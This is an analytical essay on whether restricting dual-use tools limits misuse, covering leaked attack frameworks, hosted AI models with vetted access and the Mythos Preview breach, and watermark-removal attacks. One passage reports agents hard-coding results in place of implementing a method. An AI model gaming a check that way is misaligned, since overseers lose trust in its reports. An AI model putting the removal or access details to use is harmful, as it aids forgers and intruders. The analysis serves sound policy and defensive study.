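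A restriction can keep a tool from nearly everyone who might misuse it even after a copy leaks, for example if the copy circulates only among three spy agencies. A leak is therefore a poor test of whether a restriction has failed, though people who call one a failure often mean only that a copy leaked.

Whether a restriction reduces harm also depends on what misusers do instead. If a thousand criminals switch from a restricted tool to an equally good free one, misuse of the restricted tool falls but the victims are no better off.

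### Cobalt Strike

Security teams use the program Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder inside an organisation's network. It dates from 2012, and the company now called Fortra bought it in 2020. Fortra writes that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates", so it is about as useful to a criminal as to a tester.

Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, screens every order and trial request for signs of deception and assesses whether the buyer has a plausible use for the program. It checks foreign buyers against American lists of prohibited parties and reports all export sales to the government. The trial version is worse at evading defences, and the full version puts a customer identifier into the files it generates. Fortra concedes on the Cobalt Strike website that screening reduces the risk of misuse but has limits.

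Criminals got round the screening by sharing "cracked" copies of Cobalt Strike, older versions that run without a valid licence. In November 2020 somebody posted what appeared to be the program's reconstructed source code (Paganini, 2020, *The alleged decompiled source code of Cobalt Strike toolkit leaked online*). In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service, an organisation of over 100,000 people. They took over more than 80% of its IT system and forced it offline. Microsoft estimates that hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

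By then the checks on buyers had failed to limit the number of misusers. The customer identifier was little help either, since at best it identifies the customer whose copy somebody cracked, not the criminal using it.

Fortra then added enforcement. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced joint action with Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among health organisations. A federal court in New York had allowed the three in March 2023 to act against the servers and domain names that criminals used to control infected computers. In July 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency led a police operation against 690 instances of Fortra's software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline.

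Fortra announced in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. The partners had also seized more than 200 domains. Fortra said taking down a server now took less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

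### Checking the 80% figure

Fortra has a commercial interest in this figure and can count only the copies that somebody finds, so a copy drops out of the count if a criminal hides the server better. The time to takedown has a similar weakness because, according to Cybersecurity Dive, it is measured from when somebody detects the server. A Fortra executive also told Cybersecurity Dive that the seized domains were generally under American jurisdiction, so the seizures provide little evidence about domains elsewhere.

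Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious internet activity, independently counts the servers that criminals use to control infected computers, and its figures show a slower decline. The table uses figures from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2024) and later editions. Sliver is a similar tool that has always been free and open source.

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers | Total |
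|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 6,428 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 4,013 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 4,232 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 5,284 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 5,355 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 4,118 |

The Cobalt Strike count fell sharply before the police operation of July 2024, then rose for a year. Spamhaus reported an increase of 12% in the half-year of the operation. At the end of 2024, shortly before Fortra announced its 80% figure, the count was only 34% lower than a year earlier. The count did not fall 80% below its late-2023 level until the first half of 2026.

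Fortra's figure could still be right. The two years it covers began earlier, when there may have been more cracked copies, and it may measure something different from Spamhaus's count. Suppose criminals start about 144 servers a week, or 3,737 in half a year. If each server runs for five weeks, about 720 are running at any moment. If faster takedowns cut that to one week, only about 144 are running, a fall of 80%, but Spamhaus would still find 3,737 servers in the half-year. Having to replace servers every week raises criminals' costs, so enforcement can succeed on that measure even while the count of new servers stays flat.

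The big drop came in 2026, and Spamhaus doesn't claim to know whether disruption, a change of tactics or both caused it. The number of malicious servers other than Cobalt Strike and Sliver also fell by about a third, and a general decline of that size would account for roughly half of Cobalt Strike's. Criminals may also have lost interest because defenders had got better at spotting the tool. SANS, a security training organisation, wrote years ago that security products had focused so heavily on Cobalt Strike that it had become less useful to attackers.

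Sliver's growth is the main reason to doubt that victims gained much. Spamhaus reported a 62% rise in the second half of 2025, and Sliver rose another 58% in the next six months while nearly everything else declined. If Sliver's new users are mostly people who gave up Cobalt Strike, the relevant figure is the total for both tools, which fell by 36% between late 2023 and early 2026, compared with 80% for Cobalt Strike alone. There are other substitutes too, including a newer free framework that Silent Push says criminals have already adopted.

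Other trackers saw the same shift, though less clearly. Recorded Future (2025) attributed two thirds of the control servers for offensive security tools to Cobalt Strike in 2024. Its *2025 Year in Review* put the share at about half, but the company had started detecting more of the other tools, which would lower Cobalt Strike's share even if its use did not fall. Bridewell's *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also found Cobalt Strike declining in 2024 as criminals adopted Sliver and a commercial rival, Brute Ratel.

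The early figures in the table are equally hard for supporters of restriction to explain. In late 2023 criminals ran seven times as many servers with Cobalt Strike, which they had to pirate, as with Sliver, which they could simply download. Once a cracked copy is easy to find, people seem to choose the tool they know and that works, and the legal restriction hardly affects their choice.

Enforcement probably made Cobalt Strike harder to misuse, but it needed a court order, one of the world's largest software companies and police forces in several countries. It worked by shutting down servers, which would not stop someone who removes a watermark on their own computer.

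### Fake companies and stolen exploits

Brute Ratel went on sale in December 2020 as an attack tool particularly good at avoiding detection. Its developer checked buyers, but according to SANS, criminals reportedly set up fake American companies to pass the check. Security staff investigating a ransomware attack found the tool in July 2022, two months before any cracked copy became public. At that stage the developer could still revoke a misused licence.

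In September 2022 somebody uploaded a valid copy of Brute Ratel to a public file-scanning service. *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (BushidoToken, 2022) documents that a cracked version was on offer on several criminal forums within weeks. The cracked version worked without a licence, so revoking licences could no longer prevent misuse. The developer accused a competitor of leaking the copy, but BushidoToken considers the accusation disproved, and the source remains unknown.

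The checks had kept the program from general circulation for 21 months. The leak's consequences were milder than many people feared. Spamhaus found 67 Brute Ratel servers in the second half of 2024, fewer than 2% of the number for Cobalt Strike, and a year later the tool was no longer among Spamhaus's 20 most common families. Most criminals already had a tool that worked, so the leak gave them little reason to switch.

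Attack tools can leak even when their owner means to keep them secret. In April 2017 an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of the tools exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had reportedly known about for more than five years. The NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft had issued a patch in March. Many organisations still hadn't installed it by May, when the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, including some in British hospitals.

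Secrecy kept that exploit from ordinary criminals for years, longer than either seller managed. For most of that time, the delay didn't help defenders, because Microsoft didn't know about the flaw and couldn't repair it.

### LLaMA, a week after release

Meta repeated part of this history with LLaMA, a family of language models it announced on 24 February 2023. It offered the trained models to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, and those researchers downloaded their own copies. About a week later somebody on the forum 4chan posted a link to the files, and takedown requests could not stop the files from spreading.

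Restricting LLaMA delayed public access by a week, as the earlier leak calculation would suggest. Within a month, hobbyists were running the model on laptops and other groups had turned it into chatbots.

Critics feared that the leak of Meta's LLaMA model would lead to a wave of spam and fraud. It is hard to measure how much of either came from LLaMA, because readers can't tell from a scam message which model wrote it. The leak also helped honest researchers whom Meta had not approved. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses, so the leak brought free access to a model of this kind forward by less than five months.

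### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than earlier ones at exploiting software flaws, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic hosted the model and gave no one a copy. The organisations included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

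An unauthorised group gained access to the model within days. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. It had reportedly used the model since the release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story was published. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

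Nobody in this account lied on an application, so stricter vetting of the partner organisations wouldn't have helped. The weakness was in counting organisations rather than the people with access. If a dozen approved companies each let 50 employees use the model, 600 people have a working login, in addition to the companies' contractors and the developer's own.

Even so, the incident was much less serious than the LLaMA leak, because the group seems to have had no copy to pass on, and Anthropic could shut the group out once it had found the route. But a developer can only block users it has noticed, and journalists seem to have heard about this group while it was still connected.

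Defenders appear to have used the time well. Mosk found that the firms with access disclosed many more flaws, without a clear rise in attacks. Attackers who get a similar model later can't use flaws that companies have already repaired. But Mosk could not observe how many flaws attackers would have found if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

The head start was short. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, about two months after the restricted release (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the public did not get everything that the selected organisations had. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but found it unclear how much the model helped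 in practice with discovering them.

If the trend held, other developers' models would have reached Mythos Preview's level by about November 2026. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, usually catch up with the best hosted models some months later, so a downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview should appear in the first half of 2027 if it has not done so already. Anthropic's restriction would then have given defenders between two months and a year, depending on how well the safeguards on the later public model work.

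### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI chose to admit far more people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from limiting what the models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber once they had passed its checks. Its GPT-5.4-Cyber model refused fewer of their requests for help with security work than the ordinary model did.

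OpenAI says that approved users of the later GPT-5.5 get fewer refusals in authorised security work, but that the system still restricts requests that could enable real harm. Participants include US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to American and British government testers to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

Fake companies managed to buy Brute Ratel, and a determined applicant might get through OpenAI's identity check in a similar way. OpenAI would then have to recognise the misuser by their behaviour, which is difficult because attackers and defenders both start by asking the model to find a flaw. The advantage of an identity check is that someone who maintains a small open-source program alone can apply. Anthropic's selection of organisations had no obvious place for such a person, although large companies depend on many such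 programs.

Nobody seems to have reported an outside group breaking into OpenAI's programme, but this is only weak evidence that it is safer than Anthropic's. Because the programme has thousands of users, the person most likely to misuse it is someone with a valid account, and journalists are less likely to hear about that kind of misuse than about a break-in.

### Restrictions that seem to have held

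Nighthawk is the best documented case of a restriction that mostly held. The British security company MDSec makes the tool, which is similar to Cobalt Strike, and decided to sell it in 2021 after years of watching criminals abuse other companies' tools. MDSec's *Nighthawk* describes how the company asks each buyer for details of the registered company, its ultimate owner, the locations of the users and the intended use. British export controls on intrusion software apply, and MDSec sells only to countries its general licences cover. It has refused more buyers than it has accepted.

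MDSec also requires customers to buy at least three licences, which excludes individuals and very small firms. It doesn't let prospective customers install a trial copy, because it considers self-hosted trials one of the most likely ways for a tool to leak. The few who insist on a trial use Nighthawk in a laboratory that MDSec runs. Every copy is unique and carries hidden marks that identify the customer.

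Computer Weekly reported in 2022 that the security company Proofpoint knew of no leaked version of the tool in the hands of identified attackers, but warned against assuming that this would last. MDSec complained that Proofpoint's analysis had revealed several unpublished techniques for getting past security software, which were part of what the vetting was meant to protect.

Proofpoint's warning turned out to be justified. According to MDSec's *Nighthawk 0.3.4*, the company noticed somebody offering Nighthawk for sale in December 2024 and bought the copy to examine it. MDSec used the hidden marks to trace the copy to the internal security team of a large American financial company. It ended that customer's licences and, in January 2025, gave six security companies information to help them detect the leaked version. By February, people were openly sharing parts of it. The copy dated from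 October 2022 and lacked components that it needed to run.

MDSec says it knows of no attack that used the leaked copy, and it admits that this was partly luck. It never found out how the copy got out. Strictly speaking, the restriction failed, but it delayed the leak for years. The marks also identified the source quickly enough to warn defenders before the files spread, which is the only time such a warning helps much.

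MDSec then redesigned the program so that it must connect to the company's server before it starts. This lets the company disable a leaked copy, much like the time-limited licence keys Shevlane suggested. MDSec held back new versions until the change was ready, and customers can no longer use the program entirely offline. The company doesn't claim that the new protection is uncrackable.

According to MDSec, many people had offered Nighthawk for sale before December 2024, and every offer it followed up had turned out to be a scam. This is better evidence of scarcity than the absence of known attacks, because fraudsters can sell fake copies only while buyers want the tool and can't easily find a real one. Real cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, by contrast, were plentiful.

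Successful restrictions are generally hard to observe, because an applicant who is refused and gives up leaves no evidence comparable to the files, forum posts and victims that follow a leak. A restriction can also seem to have worked when it failed, since a spy agency that steals a tool and uses it sparingly would want to keep the theft secret. Most of what outsiders know about Nighthawk comes from the company that sells it.

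Any list of examples overrepresents the tools that leaked. If companies had restricted 100 tools and five had leaked, a history of the subject would consist mostly of those five. Nobody has a list of all the restricted attack tools, so the share that leaks is unknown.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who had access | Copy handed over? | Ease of replacement | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
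| Cobalt Strike | Many paying customers | Yes | Easy, with free tools | Court order, police, rapid takedowns | Years of widespread misuse, later a decline |
| Brute Ratel | Paying customers | Yes | Easy | Licences revoked until the crack | Cracked after 21 months, limited misuse |
| NSA exploit | Agency insiders | Not to outsiders | Hard while the flaw was secret | Secrecy, then a patch | Secret for years, then enormous damage |
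| Nighthawk | Vetted teams of three or more | Yes | Fairly easy | Tracing, ended licences, warnings to defenders | Partial leak, no known misuse |
| LLaMA | Approved researchers | Yes | Possible within months | Takedown requests | Public after about a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | No | Probably possible within a year | Access can be cut off | Unauthorised use within days, no reported attacks |
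| OpenAI's vetted access | Thousands planned | No | Probably possible within a year | Identity checks and monitoring | No reported break-in |

Every tool in the table that customers could download eventually reached outsiders, at least in part. Neither hosted model's file is known to have leaked, although both models have been available for only a few months. Whether the developer hands over a copy therefore seems to matter more than how carefully it vets people, which fits the earlier argument for hosting a watermark remover. Seven well-known cases can't prove this, especially since several are well known because they went wrong.

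The amount of harm seems to depend more on how easily the tool can be replaced. Brute Ratel's leak changed little because criminals had other tools, and LLaMA's leak mattered for only a few months. The NSA's exploit was so damaging because nothing else available to criminals did the same job on so many unpatched computers. Restricting a tool is therefore hardly worthwhile unless it is hard to replace, but such tools also attract the most capable thieves.

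None of these cases shows what would have happened without the restriction. Finding out would require comparing two equally good tools released at the same time, one restricted and one free. Cobalt Strike and Sliver are the closest pair, but Cobalt Strike is older and better known, and defenders have had longer to learn to recognize it. Those differences could explain any gap in misuse between the two. The effect of the enforcement campaign is also hard to isolate, because other police operations, better detection and the rise of free tools all happened during the same years.

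The AI cases are even harder to interpret. Mythos Preview had been out for only two months when Anthropic released a similar model to the public with safeguards, and OpenAI was widening its own programme throughout that time. Attackers could use several companies' models. If attacks had risen, nobody could have said with confidence which model was responsible, and Mosk's finding of no clear rise is just as hard to attribute.

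Sellers could provide better evidence with little effort. They know whom they turned away, and some sellers buy or analyse pirated copies of their tools. A seller could publish how many applicants it refused each year and how many of those it later found using a pirated copy or a rival tool. If most of them obtained an equivalent tool within a few months, vetting buyers did little more than delay them.

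## Would withholding research code keep watermark removers scarce?

Restricting a tool achieves little if misusers can easily replace it. Websites and free programs for removing watermarks appeared soon after two recent launches, but most of these tools delete a logo or a label, which is much easier than defeating a signal hidden in the content itself.

### The tools on offer

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and put a visible logo on every video. In October, about half a dozen websites were offering to remove it. 404 Media tested three of them for its article *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and each removed the logo within seconds. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, said this was predictable because people had released similar code or services within hours of earlier launches.

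Sora's videos also carried C2PA metadata, and OpenAI said it could trace copies with its own image and audio search. Erasing the logo probably doesn't stop that search from working, but only OpenAI can run it, so it doesn't help someone who sees the video on TikTok.

Visible logos now matter less as a safeguard, because a program that erases Google's logo does something Google already allows. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible mark from AI content, though the invisible SynthID mark stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*).

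The same month, Anthropic announced that it was adding invisible watermarks to content from its Claude models. Within days, people could choose from several new web tools, older services for evading AI detectors, and a free project that more than 4,500 GitHub users had starred. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bleeping Computer, explains that these tools often strip only metadata or hidden characters. The watermark itself is in the model's choice of words, so removing it would take substantial rewriting. At least one developer admitted that his tool couldn't yet remove this kind of watermark.

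Users could not check the claims for themselves because a bias in word choice is invisible before and after an edit, and Anthropic had not released its method for detecting it. By contrast, anyone can see that a logo is gone, and a simple program can confirm that a file no longer contains hidden characters.

As a simplified example, suppose a provider secretly favours half of all words, and its model picks favoured words 65% of the time instead of 50%. A 400-word text from the model would contain about 260 favoured words, compared with about 200 in ordinary writing. A detector that requires 230 would wrongly flag fewer than two ordinary texts in a thousand. If a remover replaces a quarter of the words at random, the text still has about 245 favoured words and the detector still finds the mark. The remover has to replace about half the words before the detector misses the mark half the time.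 Without knowing which words the provider favours, nobody, including the remover's developer, can tell whether the detector would still find the mark.

People have since been able to check such claims with Google's public SynthID Detector, for pictures from the companies it covers. Where no detector is available, a remover that doesn't work can become as popular as a good one. The project's GitHub stars show that people want removers, but not that it removes anything. SC Media also warns of a supply-chain risk, since people who run unverified programs from strangers may install something harmful.

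### Do these tools use research code?

Nobody seems to have documented a popular remover that uses code from a research paper. Neither 404 Media nor SC Media traces any of the tools to published research, and most of what the tools do requires no knowledge of watermarking. Erasing a logo is ordinary video editing, and many programs can delete metadata.

This lack of evidence doesn't show that research code is harmless. Reporters were describing what the tools offered and had little reason to look for their origins. Websites also don't have to reveal what runs on their servers, so a paid service could be using a published attack without anyone knowing. Researchers could at least check the removers whose code is public for copied passages, credits and the software libraries they load. This fairly small project would provide the first real evidence on whether withholding research code affects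 the tools that people use.

### Removal with ordinary image models

Misusers may not need a specialised remover, because many image generators can also redraw an existing picture according to a written instruction. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), the team that re-tested UnMarker, used five such models, four open-source and one commercial, to remove the protection from pictures. They did not adapt the models to any particular protection.

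The study covers eight cases and six protection schemes, because three of the cases concern Mist, the artists' tool. Three of the schemes are watermarks. The other three are a protection against face manipulation, a coating that lets artists trace the use of their pictures in AI training, and Mist.

| Watermark | Detected after the best open model | Detected after another method |
|---|---|---|
| PRC, added during generation | 26% | 31% after an earlier removal attack |
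| VINE, added to a finished picture | 88% | 7% after very slight cropping |
| Tree-Ring, a semantic mark | 79% | 18% after UnMarker with cropping |

Before the attacks, the detectors found each of the three marks in all or nearly all of the pictures. On PRC, the general model did about as well as the earlier specialised attack. It hardly weakened VINE, but a trivial edit that nobody could withhold then destroyed the mark. On Tree-Ring, the commercial model did better than the open ones and reduced detection to 68%. Both kinds of model did better there than the version of UnMarker that attacks only the coarser patterns in a picture, but UnMarker was clearly the strongest once cropping was included.

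General models did even better against the other protections. After one of them redrew the pictures, the artists' coating was detectable in only 1.6% of the images from a newly trained model. Against the face protection, the success rate rose from zero to 78%, although simple smoothing already achieved 63%. When the researchers tried to strengthen the face protection against their attack, it survived in only 17% of a small test set.

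These success rates are somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried eight pairs of short instructions and usually reported the best result, but an attacker without a detector cannot tell which pair works best. In the face-protection test, success ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the wording.

Forgers who use a commercial model also risk replacing one watermark with another if the provider marks everything the model produces, as OpenAI has started to do with SynthID. The study did not examine this problem. Downloadable models avoid it because their users can switch off any marking. These models also have so many legitimate uses that restricting new ones just to protect watermarks would be hard to justify.

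Withholding the code for an attack like the earlier one on PRC therefore does very little to keep watermark removers scarce, because a downloadable model does the same job. Specialised code can still be useful, since UnMarker works better than such models on Tree-Ring. That advantage may shrink, because newer and larger image models generally removed more protection in the study than older ones.

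General language models can also remove marks hidden in computer programs. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) tested five of them by having each rewrite marked programs. Only 32.8% of the marks survived the weakest model, and only because it rewrote the programs incompletely. For ordinary text, an attack with a high removal rate can be less useful than it looks. Li and colleagues found that the attack that removed the most marks from one collection of web text was no longer the best when the rewritten text also had to stay acceptable.

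### Can an AI agent rebuild the attack from the paper?

Where specialised code is still better, withholding it works only if outsiders can't easily rebuild it, and a competent engineer often can. The machine-learning researcher Edward Raff reported in 2019 that he had reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. That took a great deal of skilled work, but AI agents may now be able to do such work for people who lack the skill.

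*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Each agent received the paper and whatever its authors had released, and had to reproduce one of the paper's main results by running the experiment. A separate AI system checked the logs to make sure the agent hadn't copied the number.

| What the paper's authors released | Best agent's success rate |
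|---|---|
| Code, data and trained models | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained models | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

These levels resemble the choices facing a watermark researcher, who can publish everything, hold back the trained models, or hold back the code as well. The success rates suggest that each restriction makes rebuilding harder. But each level contains different papers, and those without code may be harder to rebuild for other reasons. The lowest rate is based on only five successes in 33 papers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 32%.

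An attacker's task is easier than the test in some ways. The agents had to come close to the published number, but a remover that works half as well may be good enough for an attacker. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, ten attempts would have about an 80% chance of at least one success. In practice the chance is lower, because an agent that misunderstands a paper will often misunderstand it again.

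None of the four agents was among the strongest available in 2026. In PaperBench, another test, agents try to rebuild 20 papers from scratch, and reported scores vary widely. The system in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) averaged 31% and 34% in two set-ups, while a table published by Qwen, Alibaba's AI model team, lists 93% for its own Qwen3.8-Max and between 80% and 91% for three American models. In *AutoMark* (2026), agents designed all of the paper's new text watermarks themselves, which is arguably harder than rebuilding a paper, although people had to do much of the analysis of why the designs succeeded.

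Four months of progress between the two publications can hardly explain such a gap, so they probably used different versions of the test or different grading. Even so, the higher scores suggest that 15% is well below what the best agents can do. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) give an agent an hour to recreate a figure that they have removed from a paper. They trained a small model to direct a coding agent, and it scored 6% to 8% higher on average than two leading agents working alone. It was also less likely to hard-code results instead of implementing the method. A forger would need a working implementation, since hard-coded results would not remove watermarks even if they fooled a careless grader.

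A provider could train its agents to refuse requests to build watermark removers, though some of those requests might come from developers testing a watermark. The best overall agent in Salunkhe and colleagues' test was a downloadable model, which users can run without such refusals.

Agents also make published code more useful to unskilled people. The organisers of *CORE-Bench Hard*, which tests whether agents can rerun released research code, have declared the test solved after a decisive run submitted by Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers who broke Glaze. The test is easier than RECLAIM because all its papers had code known to work. People who can't install a research program can increasingly ask an agent to do it, so more potential misusers can use published working code than a few years ago.

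### Why a proven remover could still be valuable

Because there are so many unproven removers, one that is known to work may be more useful to misusers. A forger choosing among a dozen websites that all promise success doesn't know which to trust. A published attack comes with measured results, often checked by reviewers, showing that it works and against which watermarks. The paper alone provides this evidence, but releasing the code as well lets the forger use the attack straight away.

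Effective attacks may also be fairly rare, even among published ones. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, ran several research attacks against PRC marks. UnMarker removed the mark from all 186 pictures, while an older regeneration attack removed it from only two. A misuser who downloads research code at random could easily pick an attack that barely works against the mark in question. But papers comparing attacks show which ones work, and someone who knows that can do much better.

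### Traces that removal leaves behind

Goonatilake and Ateniese's main finding is that removing a watermark tends to leave evidence of the removal. A forger wants the picture to pass as an ordinary photograph, so removing the provider's mark isn't enough if a forensic program can recognise that the picture has been through a remover.

Researchers trained a neural network for each of six attacks to tell attacked pictures from ordinary ones. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, each network recognised at least 99% of the attacked pictures. The older regeneration attack left detectable traces even though it removed hardly any watermarks, and the network trained on it recognised nearly all of its output.

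They then checked how often one picture met all of a forger's requirements, using 150 pictures for each of five attacks.

| Attack | Mark gone | Close enough to the original | Trace not recognised | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided regeneration | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Older regeneration | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes to the generator's internal representation | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
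| Many small repaintings | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the 750 pictures passed. This is strong evidence against these attacks as they stand, but the forensic networks had an advantage because each was trained on the output of the attack it was meant to detect. A forger with a new or private remover might escape detection. Recompression of the kind many websites apply also reduced the recognition of UnMarker's output to 70%.

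Defenders may not need many examples of an attack. In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate detector for each of 23 kinds of processing, using only 100 attacked pictures for each. On average, the detectors recognised 83% to 88% of processed pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%. They did slightly worse on pictures with watermarks they hadn't trained on. The figures may be slightly too high because Yang and colleagues set the thresholds on the test pictures.

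Twelve of those 23 kinds of processing are ordinary changes to a picture's signal or shape, which honest people might make too. A positive result is therefore evidence about a picture's history but not about anyone's intentions. Goonatilake and Ateniese also advise against treating a detector's score as proof of malicious removal. Their networks wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of pictures that had been through lighter, harmless versions of the processing.

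Even a 1% false-positive rate is too high for automatic scanning. Suppose that 1,000 of a million uploaded pictures have been through a remover and a detector recognises 99% of them. It correctly flags 990 pictures and wrongly flags 9,990 others, so only about 9% of the flagged pictures have been through a remover. The same test is much more useful to an investigator who already has good reason to suspect a particular picture. If there is a 50% chance beforehand that the picture has been through a remover, a positive result raises it to 99%.

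Better removers could also leave no trace. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove this for an idealised case in which a picture consists of content, which has to stay, and fine detail, which can vary. If a remover keeps the content and randomly redraws the detail as it would occur in clean pictures of that content, its output has exactly the same distribution as clean pictures, so no test can tell them apart. Nobody knows how to build such a remover for a real image generator. When the two researchers tried to steer an existing attack towards cleaner results, 26 of 30 pictures lost their watermark but showed traces of removal, while the other four showed no trace but kept their watermark.

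Another option for partial release is to withhold an attack's code but publish pictures it has altered, which could still help defenders. In their forensic work, Goonatilake and Ateniese couldn't get the code for one of the six attacks, but its developers had published about 10,000 attacked pictures, enough to train a network that recognised 99.5% of the attack's output. Researchers should preferably leave out the marked originals, because someone could use before-and-after pairs to train an imitation of the attack, as LightShed's developers did with the artists' tools.

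### Generators that add no watermark

Someone who wants to publish an unmarked fake can also use a generator that adds no watermark. Farid told 404 Media that OpenAI was fairly good at using safeguards such as watermarks, but that it was "just a matter of time" before somebody released a comparable model without them. Users can already run downloadable image models and leave out the marking step.

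A person who has installed a downloadable model to strip marks could usually have made a similar fake with it from the start, which limits how much harm any remover can do. A remover helps mainly when the generator that adds the mark is clearly better than the downloadable model, or when the person doesn't want to switch from a service they already know.

A remover also helps someone who already has a marked fake and wants to hide where it came from. Switching to another generator can't hide the origin of an existing picture. A good remover could therefore harm the victim of a fake already in circulation more than it could harm the public through future fakes.

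### Which releases would change misuse

Nobody has measured misuse after any of these kinds of release, so the last column is a judgement based on how easily people can get the same ability elsewhere.

| Release | What misusers can already use | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that strips logos or metadata | Many free equivalents | Practically none |
| Code for an attack no better than a general model | The general model | Very small |
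| A paper on a stronger attack, without code | Their own skills or an AI agent | Small, but growing as agents improve |
| Working code for a stronger attack on a widely used mark | A rebuilt version, with some effort | Possibly substantial |
| The same attack with trained models and a simple interface | A rebuilt version, with more effort | Probably the largest |
| Attacked pictures without their originals | Little that would help removal | Very small, with some benefit to defenders |

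Most published attacks probably belong in the second row, at least for marks that general models remove well. Withholding the code for these attacks mainly inconveniences people who want to test a watermark. Restriction makes much more sense for an attack that is fast, clearly beats general models, and works on a mark found in billions of pictures.

Researchers can check which kind of attack they have before publishing. They can compare it with several general models, using the same pictures and quality limits. If the attack is clearly better, they can give the draft paper, without the code, to a strong agent and see whether it builds a working remover. Salunkhe and colleagues capped each attempt at 96 hours on a powerful graphics processor, which costs at most $192 at the rate they used, plus the cost of running the agent. If the agent succeeds, withholding the code will delay a determined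 misuser by days at most. If it fails, withholding the code may be worthwhile for a while, and the team can repeat the test whenever a clearly better agent comes out.
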